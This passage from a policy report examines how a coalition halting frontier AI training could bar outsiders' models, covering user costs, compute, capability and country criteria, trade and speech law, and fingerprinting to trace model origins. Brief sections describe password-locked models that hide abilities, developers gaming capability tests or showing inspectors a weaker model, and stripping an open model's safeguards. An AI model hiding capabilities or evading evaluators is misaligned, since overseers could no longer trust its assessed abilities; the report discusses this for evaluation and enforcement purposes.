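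But Washington could also make the switch more disruptive. If a coalition gave its users time to switch, as the United States did with Kaspersky's software, the US government could order American developers to cut members off on the first day. Chinese models that members have already downloaded would be the obvious emergency replacement, because nobody can withdraw them, but the ban would cover them too.

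### What companies would have to replace

American companies use Chinese models mainly because they are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. In a letter that the House Homeland Security Committee published in July 2026, the chairmen of the two House committees also acknowledged that these models give companies an alternative to a few proprietary ones.

In the same month, the Little Tech Association, which represents about 200 startups, investors and small technology companies, asked President Trump not to restrict access to Chinese open-weight models. Suhail Doshi, a founder and member of the association, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" and that the survivors would have to pay Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Explained*. The association argued that banning downloads would not stop the models from spreading and asked for targeted safeguards instead, as Herald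 Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban* reports.

Startups that use cheap models have good reason to exaggerate the harm from a ban on Chinese AI, and the available figures suggest that most American companies would not notice one immediately. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was widely quoted as saying that 80% of startups used Chinese models. He later explained that he meant 80% of the 20% to 30% that run open models, or 16% to 24% of all startups pitching to his firm, according to CIW News' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*.

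Fortune (2026) reports that 6.1% of businesses that buy AI through the payments company Ramp paid for platforms that host open models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. This is a rough guide to the use of non-American models, because the platforms also host American ones and the figure leaves out companies that run downloaded models themselves.

The cost to a company depends on how much of its budget goes on AI. Suppose an American replacement costs three times as much as a Chinese model. Total costs would rise by 20% for a startup that spends 10% of its budget on the Chinese model, but by only 0.2% for a retailer that spends 0.1%. The threefold price is invented, but the example shows why startups organised against a ban and large retailers did not.

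Switching also takes time. The food delivery company DoorDash told the House committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately but might need up to six months for one built into a larger system, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Kaspersky's customers had about 100 days, which would be too short for such systems. Companies that want open weights would also have to accept weaker models, since the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a comparison the committees cite, behind six Chinese models.

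Middle powers would have to replace far more of the AI they use. National Law Review reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI and, by one count, all 50 of the top-ranked models. Among developers elsewhere, France's Mistral is closest to the frontier, but its main model falls short of it.

Many supposedly national models are also built on foreign ones. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think and the latest version of Singapore's SEA-LION both use Alibaba's Qwen, and more than a third of the national projects that start from an open model use an American one. A strict ban could therefore force members to give up AI they think of as their own.

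### How the gap would grow

Users would mostly have to replace foreign models only once, but they would miss out on more improvements every year. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a Capabilities Index, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, outsiders' models would pull 28 points ahead of members' models in two years. The same gap separates GPT-4 (125.8), OpenAI's best model when Italy blocked ChatGPT, from GPT-5.2 (153.8), released in December 2025.

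How much of this gap the ban would cause depends on who is in the coalition. The table shows estimates of how far the best AI outside the coalition would be ahead of the best AI inside. The estimates assume that members keep every model they had at the start, their AI does not improve, and outsiders' AI improves by 14 points a year.

Chinese developers start seven months behind American ones in this estimate. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, and in July it found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model about six months older. Developers in all other countries start two years behind, in line with the guess by Scher and colleagues.

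| Coalition | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Middle powers | 14 points | 28 points | 42 points |
| US-led, without China | 6 points | 20 points | 34 points |
| United States and China | none | none | 14 points |

In a coalition led by both superpowers, users would miss out on AI progress because of the halt itself, and for the first two years no better foreign AI would exist for the ban to keep out. In a coalition of middle powers, users could buy the latest American models without the ban, so the ban would cause nearly all of the gap between the AI they have and the best available.

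The middle powers' figures are probably too low, since a ban would also take away many models these countries use now. Even if the ban let them keep existing American models, members could use most of these only while the developers or cloud companies that host them kept them running.

The figures for a US-led coalition may be too high. The House committees found that much of China's apparent progress relies on abilities copied from American models. If American models stopped improving, Chinese developers would soon have nothing better to copy.

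Nobody knows how much money a point on the index is worth. A company that uses AI to sort letters may be satisfied with an old model for years, but a software company could lose customers to foreign competitors with better tools. The companies that lose most would have a growing reason to press their governments to leave the agreement.

### What members might gain

Some of the money that users now spend on foreign AI would go to companies that train models in the coalition. A commentary in Fortune (2026) calls a ban on Chinese models "a tariff on your own developers", meaning the many American companies that build on those models. But American companies that train their own models would gain customers. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, had warned about the risks of Chinese models, while the head of Nvidia, which sells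 chips to all kinds of AI companies, called the models "excellent" and defended their use.

In a middle-power coalition, Mistral would benefit in the same way. Governments usually justify protecting a young industry by arguing that it will catch up with foreign competitors. Under a halt, Mistral could not use its extra income to train a model beyond the limits, so its users might pay for its protection indefinitely. Mistral could still spend the money on improving its products and running its existing models more cheaply.

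The ban would also reduce members' exposure to unsafe foreign AI in their own systems. The House committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics.

A ban would do much less against attackers, because criminals would ignore it and those outside the coalition would not be subject to it. The committees report that it cost an estimated $4,400 to weaken the safeguards on Zhipu's newest open-weight model, which cut its refusal rate from about 95% of requests to between 3% and 6%. In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into several large South Korean banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

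### Exemptions for research, security and defence

Members would therefore need to let some people keep using barred AI. Security testers are the clearest case, because they can't prepare for attacks that use a foreign model they have never tried. The coalition would also need tests like those of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to find out how quickly outsiders were advancing. An exemption could let approved laboratories run open-weight models on computers with no internet connection, and the developers would earn nothing from this. Closed models would be harder to test, since the developer or its government could refuse access.

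Research is a much broader category, and the American defence law already allows waivers for it. A university could use a barred model to study how the model behaves, to design a drug, or to write software that a company later sells. If the exemption covered all of these uses, businesses could move their use of foreign AI into university partnerships. Members could limit the exemption to research on the models themselves, but their scientists would then lose tools that scientists elsewhere still had.

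An exemption for defence would be the hardest to refuse. When the Commerce Department began to ease its restrictions on Mythos in June, it first restored access for about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, as Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports. Armies and power companies in a halt coalition would ask for similar treatment, especially if their enemies had the banned models.

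Military contracts could replace much of the revenue the ban was meant to deny developers. Voters might also ask why their government was buying AI that it considered too dangerous for them to use. An exemption would help middle powers only if Washington agreed to supply the models, and it would have little reason to do so while they barred American companies from their markets.

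## Should a ban go by capability, training compute or country, and what does the law allow?

Members have to decide which AI to bar before they can decide who may keep using it. They could base the ban on how much compute went into training a model, what the model can do, or which country it comes from.

Four imaginary systems show where these criteria give different results. A company in a member state and a company outside the coalition each have a small translation model trained with 10^21 FLOP and a frontier model, among the most capable in the world, trained with 10^26 FLOP. The member company trained its frontier model before the halt, and the outside company trained its own afterwards. Suppose the compute rule bars every model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the capability rule bars every model that scores above a fixed level on tests of hacking, weapons knowledge and AI research.

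| System | Compute rule | Capability rule | Country rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's translation model | allows | allows | allows |
| Outsider's translation model | allows | allows | bars |
| Member's frontier model | bars, unless older models are exempt | bars, unless older models are exempt | allows |
| Outsider's frontier model | bars, if the compute estimate is right | bars, if the tests bring out its ability | bars |

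The country rule bars the outsider's translation model, and whether that is a mistake depends on the purpose of the ban. The model is harmless, so barring it makes nobody safer. But if the company is training a frontier model, translation income helps pay for that training, and a coalition that wants to put pressure on the company would want to stop those sales too.

The other two rules would ban the member's frontier model. For members to keep their existing models, the coalition would have to exempt those trained before the halt. An exemption based on date alone would also let in outsiders' older models, and somebody would have to check when the outsiders had finished training them.

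### Training compute

Several governments already use training compute to decide which models need extra attention, but none bans the sale of a model for exceeding a compute threshold.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft, monitored training | 10^22 | approval and inspection |
| MIRI's draft, prohibited training | 10^24 | no training above this |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | extra safety duties |
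| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | transparency and incident reports |
| China's draft export rules | 10^26 | licence to export the weights |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk". Its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can put a model below the threshold in the same category, for example because it has a very large number of business users. California's 2025 law SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

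A coalition could not simply adopt the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP or the Californian one of 10^26, because outsiders could then sell models that members' own companies may not train. Scher and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is five times as much as members could use under their draft, but below both thresholds.

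Any fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is slightly less than a threefold fall each year. If it fell exactly threefold each year, a model as good as today's 10^26 FLOP model would need less than 10^24 FLOP after about four years and ten weeks. An outsider could then sell it in the coalition without breaking the compute rule.

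Epoch's plausible range for the halving time is five to 14 months, so the same hundredfold fall could take anywhere from a little under three years to almost eight.

The coalition could cut its threshold by two-thirds every year to keep up with better training methods. But after seven years, a limit that began at 10^24 would be about 4.6 × 10^20, and it would bar both translation models even though they would be no more dangerous than before. Scher and colleagues expect better methods to let capable models fall below the threshold, and they would restrict research into those methods as well as the training itself. Those restrictions would bind only members, so outsiders could continue the research and publish it.

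Measuring the compute is a further problem. Inside the coalition, inspectors could look at chips and records. For an outsider, members would have to estimate. When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, a common rule of thumb gives the answer:

*Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

DeepSeek reported that V3, the model from which it made R1, has 37 billion active parameters (the weights used for each token) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (usually words or parts of words). Multiplying these two figures by six, the approximate number of operations per parameter per token in training, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 4 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues give for R1. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, but nobody can work out the number of tokens from them, so a developer that wanted to stay under a limit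 could report fewer tokens than it used.

If a developer publishes nothing, analysts have to estimate training compute from its chips. Ten thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. At 20% of peak the figure halves, and an outside analyst may not know the actual speed, the number of days or how many of the chips were used for other work. Such an estimate can distinguish a translation model from a frontier model, but not a model that took 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP from one that took 0.9 × 10^24. A company barred over so small a difference would have good grounds to sue.

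The law also has to include a rule for counting training compute. Chips can do less precise arithmetic faster, so MIRI's draft counts either the total number of operations or the equivalent number at a standard precision, whichever is higher. Modified models need another rule, usually based on how much compute the modification added.

### Capability

A capability rule would target the danger more directly, and it would still cover dangerous models if they could be trained with less compute. But it would depend on testers whom both the coalition and the courts trust.

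The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most experience rating foreign models. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, including tests of programming, hacking and science. It ran the Chinese models from their published weights on its own computers. It later estimated how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by comparing that model's results with those of earlier American models.

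Such tests rank models fairly well, but a ban needs a cut-off, and a ranking doesn't supply one. A low score may also reflect a poor test, because the same model can do much better with the right tools, more time to work or a little further training. A developer that knew the cut-off could train its model to score below it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to do well only when the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples usually brought the hidden ability back, which is encouraging for testers of open-weight models. Testers of a hosted service can't retrain the model unless the developer lets them.

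Hosted services can also change after the test. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked GPT-4 in March and again in June whether certain numbers were prime. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, though the service's name stayed the same. There is no sign of deceit in that case, but a barred developer could offer inspectors a weak model and customers a strong one. The coalition would have to keep testing while the service was on sale.

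The timing of tests matters most for models with open weights. If testing starts after release, thousands of people may have copied the model before CAISI or its equivalent has a result. A country could instead admit models only after they pass, as with medicines. The maker of the translation model would then have to pay for tests that are only necessary for frontier models, so a practical capability rule would probably exempt models below some low compute threshold.

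Middle powers have few institutions that could carry out a capability ban. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, and none outside the EU required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on its findings. A middle-power coalition would need to write the definitions and give somebody that power before a ban could start.

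### Country

Banning AI by country looks the simplest, and governments have mostly chosen this approach so far. They can name individual developers, as the American defence law does with DeepSeek and High Flyer, or name countries and bar every company those countries control.

A list of developers is easy to apply because a cloud company can check whether a model's maker is on it. But somebody has to keep adding names, and a listed company can move its work to a new company.

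The American TikTok law of 2024 names TikTok and also defines when a company is controlled by a foreign adversary. The adversaries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company is under adversary control if it has its headquarters or main business in one of those countries, if people or firms from there own at least 20% of it, or if they direct what it does. The Commerce Department's list of adversaries for technology deals is longer and includes Cuba.

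This approach would work badly for a halt agreement. Canada or Germany would be unlikely to call the United States an adversary, so a middle-power coalition would need a neutral term, such as "non-member". A 20% ownership test would require France to bar a French developer if American investors held a fifth of its shares, but without such a test an American company could sell the same models through a French subsidiary.

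Companies also move between countries. Manus, which makes AI agents, began in China and relocated to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Chinese officials reviewed the deal and had it reversed (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). A coalition that classified companies by headquarters would have treated Manus as Singaporean, even though Beijing still treated it as Chinese.

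A country rule does have one advantage for a coalition that wants new members. When a state joins, its companies regain market access the same day, without having to retest their models or recalculate their compute.

### China's draft export rules

Governments can also combine these criteria, as the Biden administration did in January 2025 with a compute threshold and a ranking of countries. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* describes a leaked draft that divided the world into three tiers. The draft would have kept the weights of the most advanced American models, those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, from countries such as China and Russia. The Trump administration withdrew the final rule in May 2025.

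China published its own mixed test on 16 October 2026, when its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology of any model that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

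The compute test would not cover any models yet. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached the threshold of 10^26 FLOP by 20 October, and that the largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that. The size test would cover four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, but none of DeepSeek's.

Chinese developers have too few chips for the largest training runs, so many build models with a huge number of parameters and use only a small part of them for each piece of text. This keeps training compute low and the parameter count high, so the second test suits China better. Developers can easily avoid that test by stopping just short of two trillion parameters, but many will not want to. Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to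 exert control over key tech* (2026).

The ranking test would still catch models as training became cheaper, since there is always a top ten. But the draft names no ranking body, and existing rankings often disagree. Ranking in the top ten for overall performance, safety, training efficiency or number of user calls could be enough to require a licence, so a popular but weak model might need one. A halt coalition that copied this test could bar harmless models in the top ten and admit dangerous ones ranked lower.

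The draft also has a separate test based on training data. A model trained on data that the Chinese government classes as "important" would need a licence. One exception covers models that meet several security conditions and whose training data included no more than 0.1% important data, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). An outsider would find that share even harder to check than training compute.

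The controls do not cover services, so a Chinese company could offer a restricted model abroad through an API, an app or online software without a licence. It could also put a lightweight version on customers' devices without one. It would need a licence to install the model on computers abroad, although the licence would be automatic in some cases, such as when the company uses its own overseas cloud.

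This makes sense for a government that wants to keep technology at home while its companies earn money abroad. A market ban with the same exemption would leave most of the developers' foreign income untouched.

If Beijing used its proposed AI export controls to stop developers from publishing their best weights, it would do the hardest part of a US-led coalition's work. But the draft excludes technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry has promised to license open-source releases automatically, almost as soon as a company applies. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, doubts that anyone yet knows how this would work in practice. He thinks the rules could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies.

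Comments closed on 15 November, but the ministries had not published a final text by early December, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes a proposal. One part, a requirement that companies register before they export any of the listed technologies, has applied since 16 October. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a social-media account of the state broadcaster as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then released weights within a week. So far, then, the system has not stopped the best-known developers from publishing.

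The ministry says it will remove technologies from the list as they become outdated. A halt coalition would instead have to tighten its thresholds over time.

### Discrimination and the shrimp case

Most states that might join a halt agreement, and most that might refuse, belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its rules on goods forbid a member to treat one member's products worse than similar products from another, or to treat imports worse than domestic products. They also generally forbid import bans. A ban based on country would break all these rules unless an exception covered it.

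The rules on services are looser. A state must still treat suppliers from different WTO members alike, with some exceptions. But it only has to open its market, and treat foreign companies no worse than its own, in sectors where it has promised to do so. Many states made such promises for computer services in the 1990s.

A country's old trade commitments can cover new services. In 2005, in a case brought by Antigua, the WTO's appeal judges ruled that an American commitment on recreational services included gambling, although the United States argued that it had never agreed to open its market to online gambling. They also ruled that a complete ban on foreign gambling websites broke that commitment. The judges accepted that the ban protected public morals, but American law also seemed to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. A coalition that barred outsiders' frontier models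 while its own companies kept selling theirs would face the same complaint.

Nobody has settled whether an AI model is a good or a service. A car with a model inside is a good, and access through an API is almost certainly a service, but downloaded weights could be either. WTO members have argued since 1998 about how to treat downloaded software, and the EU has generally favoured the rules on services. A 2009 ruling against China also supports treating downloads as services, since the judges held that China's promise on distributing sound recordings covered music delivered online. The general prohibition on import bans applies to weights if they are goods, but if they are services, whether a ban is allowed depends on what each country has promised. It is also unclear whether a free download counts as trade at all.

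The shrimp case shows how a coalition might defend its ban. A 1989 American law barred shrimp from countries whose trawlers did not use devices that let sea turtles escape the nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the appeal judges accepted that an exception for natural resources allowed the United States to restrict imports to protect turtles. But they objected that it had required other countries to adopt nearly the same programme as its own, rejected shrimp caught with the devices if the country as a whole lacked approval, and negotiated seriously with only some of the countries.

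The United States kept the law but applied it differently. It accepted foreign programmes that were comparably effective and tried to negotiate an agreement with the countries that had complained. Malaysia challenged the United States again and lost in 2001.

A market ban would therefore be easier to defend if it depended on how developers train their models. It could bar any developer that had exceeded the training limits, wherever it was based, and admit those that could show they had not. The outsider's translation model would be allowed if its maker had trained nothing larger. This would also answer the objection that its sales might pay for frontier research, because a company that also did such research would be barred from selling any of its models. Compliance would be hard to prove, since inspectors would need access to chips in a country that had refused to join.

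The coalition would still need an exception, because two models can be similar products even if one took far more compute to train. The obvious choice is the exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health. In 2001 the appeal judges used it to uphold France's ban on asbestos. They held that countries may choose their own level of protection and rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. That would help the coalition if other governments don't share its fears about superintelligence.

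But asbestos had already killed people, and the French ban clearly reduced exposure to it. A market ban on AI would work less directly. The coalition's lawyers would have to show that lost sales slow an outsider's research, and the evidence for that is weak.

### National security

The other possible defence is the security exception, which lets a state take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security. Unless the action concerns matters such as arms or nuclear material, the state must take it in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". American governments have long argued that each state decides for itself when the exception applies.

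A WTO panel first ruled on the national security exception in 2019, after Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking goods in transit. The panel sided with Russia because relations between the two countries had clearly reached the level of an emergency. But it held that panels could check whether an emergency existed and whether the measure had any plausible connection with it. A year later, another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but found no plausible link between it and Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute a pirate broadcaster.

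In December 2022, World Trade Organization panels rejected the United States' security arguments for its tariffs on steel and aluminium, finding that a worldwide surplus of metal was not an "emergency in international relations". Another panel rejected the American requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as Chinese. The United States refused to accept the rulings.

On this reading, a US-led group could point to years of tension with China, though the Hong Kong ruling suggests that tension alone may not be enough. A middle-power coalition would have to claim an emergency in its relations with the United States, which is an ally of many of its likely members. It might argue that the race to build superintelligence is itself the emergency, an argument no panel has considered. The United States could hardly object in principle, since on its own view the coalition's members would be free to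 judge for themselves whether an emergency exists.

A coalition that included the United States and China could also ask the UN Security Council to order all countries to shut out AI from states that broke the limits. WTO rules on goods and services have a separate exemption for action that states take under the UN Charter to maintain peace, so an order would make the ban much easier to defend. Russia, France and Britain could each veto the order.

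Losing a WTO case might not matter much in the short term. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeal body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses can therefore appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. The EU, China, Canada, Japan and several others have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, so China could get a final ruling in a case against most of a middle-power coalition. The United States has not joined that arrangement and has usually relied on its own tariffs.

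### TikTok and the right to receive information

American speech law would matter mainly if the United States joined the coalition. The closest precedent is the Supreme Court's decision of 17 January 2025 on the TikTok law, which barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it.

TikTok and some of its users argued that this violated their First Amendment right to free speech. The Court upheld the law without dissent. It assumed that the First Amendment applied but found that the law concerned foreign control and did not single out any opinion. Such a law has to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The justices found that this law did, because TikTok collected personal data on 170 million Americans and China could obtain it. They did not rely on the government's other argument, that China might manipulate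 what users saw.

The same reasoning could support a ban on a Chinese chatbot, because people tell chatbots so much about themselves. A chatbot's answers are also less certain to count as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

There are good arguments on the other side. The Court stressed that its decision was narrow and depended on TikTok's size and the amount of data it gathered. A law against all non-members' AI would cover companies in friendly countries, and many of those companies have few American users. If Congress justified the ban by citing opinions in foreign models' output, the courts would apply a much stricter test.

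Published weights are a harder case because the privacy argument doesn't apply when a model runs on the user's own computer. A ban would stop people from obtaining a file, and Americans have a right to receive information from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from foreign countries.

Courts have also treated computer code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption programs, whose export the government was restricting. Programmers read and discuss source code, but nobody can learn much by reading a trillion weights directly, so supporters of a ban can argue that weights are closer to a machine than to a book. They can also cite a 2001 decision in which another appeals court accepted that a program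 for copying DVDs was speech but banned a website from posting it because of what the program did. Researchers who study weights would reply that they do learn from them, and that weights contain the results of the developer's work, as a scientific paper might.

A president acting without a new law would face an extra obstacle. The emergency powers act behind the Kaspersky ban does not let the government restrict imports of "information or informational materials". Congress added this exemption in 1988 to protect books, films and similar works, and in 1994 extended it to any format or means of transmission. When President Trump tried to ban TikTok under the act in 2020, two federal judges blocked him, partly because of the exemption. Congress avoided the problem in 2024 by passing a separate law.

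Whether weights are informational materials is an open question. The government would argue that Congress had in mind works that people read or watch, and that a model is a tool. Opponents would point out that the wording is broad and that anyone can download the weights for free. A hosted service is easier to regulate under the act, because the government can argue that it is restricting a commercial service. If the US joined a halt agreement, the government would be safer asking Congress for a new law, though this would remove only the exemption, and the First Amendment would still apply.

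Middle powers also have laws protecting speech. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to receive information "regardless of frontiers" but allows restrictions necessary for national security or public safety. In 2022 the EU banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik after the invasion of Ukraine, and the EU's General Court upheld the ban on RT's French channel that July, partly because the ban was temporary and reversible. A ban on AI from countries outside a halt might last much longer, since Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades.

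## Can a test show which model another one came from?

An agency enforcing a ban by country has to find out where each model came from, and a model's name is poor evidence. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Developers can state on the site which model they started from, but nobody verifies this, and in an earlier count more than 60% of the models had no stated parent. In 2024 a project called Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a Chinese model.

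Researchers have developed many ways to test whether one model came from another. They look for a fingerprint, a measurable trait of a model's weights or outputs that connects it to another model. How well this works depends on what the agency wants to know.

| Question | What the agency needs | What a fingerprint can show |
|---|---|---|
| Is this service running a known model? | answers from the service and from a genuine copy | whether the answers differ |
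| Were these weights made from known weights? | both sets of weights, or thousands of answers | usually a clear result, unless somebody has disguised the model |
| Was this model distilled from another? | answers from both models, and often earlier versions or training details | weak evidence |
| Was this model trained outside the coalition? | records of the training | nothing |

Fingerprint tests alone can't show in which country a model was trained or how many chips were used, because the weights don't contain that information and the tests only compare a suspect model with a reference copy. A match helps only if the agency already knows where the reference model came from. If a non-member developer trains a new model from scratch and a company in a member state publishes it under its own name, every test will come back negative because there is no earlier model to match.

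### Checking what a service runs

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for users who can only send questions to a service. The tester sends the same 25 prompts, about ten times each, to the service and to a genuine copy of the model, because a model usually words its answer differently each time. A program then measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions where they have the same token.

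*Distance = similarity within set A + similarity within set B − 2 × similarity between A and B*

If both sets come from the same model, two answers from different sets will on average be as similar as two from the same set, and the distance will be close to zero. Gao and colleagues set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. At that setting, it detected compressed or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials. When the service had switched to a different model altogether, the test caught every switch except some within Meta's Llama family, where it caught about three-quarters.

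In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar.

The test is cheap enough for routine inspections, but it shows only whether two models are the same. After light fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, it reported a model as different from the original more than half the time. A service running a slightly modified version of a barred model could therefore be reported as running a different model and appear to comply with the ban. Results that find no difference are also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial resellers of AI services, warns that such a result covers only the answers sampled.

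### Comparing the weights

An agency that has both models' weights can compare them directly to test whether one model came from the other. The simplest method treats each model's weights as one long list of numbers and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. A score of 1 means they point the same way, and a score near 0 means no relation. This works for ordinary fine-tuning, which changes each weight only slightly, but it can fail after heavier training. HuRef, a method from 2023, instead compares combinations of weights that should stay stable when a developer alters the model.

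*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares two models using their activations, the numbers that a layer produces as it processes text. It runs both models on the same 200 statements and calculates, for each model, how similar every statement's activations are to those of every other statement. It then compares the two patterns of similarity. This works even if one model is much smaller than the other, because both patterns cover the same 200 statements.

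Models derived from Llama 2 had an average similarity to it of 0.96, compared with 0.24 for unrelated models. The table shows the same paper's results for different kinds of change. The merging row shows the lowest score among three parents.

| Change to the original model | Plain weight comparison | HuRef's measure | REEF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuning on 370 million tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
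| Fine-tuning on 13 billion tokens | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning on 700 billion tokens | 0.01 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Cutting it down to 1.3 billion parameters | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| Merging the weights of three models | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

REEF is less precise when the candidates include close relatives of the real parent. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran it on 22 suspect models with close relatives included. REEF ranked the real parent first in 15 cases and in the top three in 21. This hardly matters for a ban by country, since one developer usually makes the whole family, but it could matter a great deal under a compute rule, because a developer's small model might fall below the threshold and its larger model above it.

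Similarity scores also come with no set threshold for concluding that one model came from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical test instead. A model's weights start as random numbers, and these influence which of the thousands of units in a layer does which job. Unit 17 in one model should therefore resemble unit 17 in another only by chance, unless one model started from the other's weights. The test pairs each unit in the first model with its closest counterpart in the second and checks whether the paired units have the same number. It combines the results from all layers into a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this close if the models had started independently.

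Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models that shared the same design. They identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values below 10^-300. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used in its original training. They also trained two nearly identical models on the same data from different random starts, and the test correctly found no link between them.

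They also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked model from France's Mistral, was derived from Meta's Llama 2. A middle-power coalition that relied on the developer's name would have classified Miqu as French.

The exact p-values require both models to have the same design, and they are unreliable if somebody has disguised the weights. Zhu and colleagues built a second test for those cases. It gives no mathematical guarantee, but it produced sensible results on 141 unrelated pairs and still found the link after they retrained single layers from scratch. It can also identify which parts of a model came from another.

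Researchers disagree about how well fingerprints stand up to a developer who is trying to hide a model's origin. Zhang and colleagues found that training a model to escape REEF ruined its abilities. But Bin Adil and Aamir point to later attacks that defeated fingerprints previously thought robust, and they don't claim that their own tool would catch everyone. In October 2026, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and Zhang) reported a new method that withstood fine-tuning, compression, merging and deliberate attacks. The method's inventors ran these tests themselves, and earlier methods also did well when their own inventors tested them. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that existing approaches fail in many cases where the models are closely related.

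### Screening and merged models

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool comes closest to what an agency would need for routine screening. It combines four kinds of weight comparison and reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model of about 15 gigabytes, so a laptop can check one in about two minutes. They tested it on 15 models whose origins the publishers had documented. It identified all 13 parents in its database and produced no false matches in 107 other comparisons. When the evidence is inconclusive, the tool gives no verdict, because its designers consider a false match worse than a missed one.

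The tool can also estimate the recipe of a merged model. Most merging methods take a weighted average of the parents' weights:

*Merged model ≈ a × parent A + b × parent B, where a + b = 1*

A program can estimate the proportion of each parent in a merged model by finding the values that best reproduce it. In one merge with a published recipe, the estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions. A ban could therefore set percentage limits for merged models, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemical mixtures. But the program needs fingerprints of all the parents, and its estimates are less certain if someone fine-tuned the model after merging.

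### When only the answers are available

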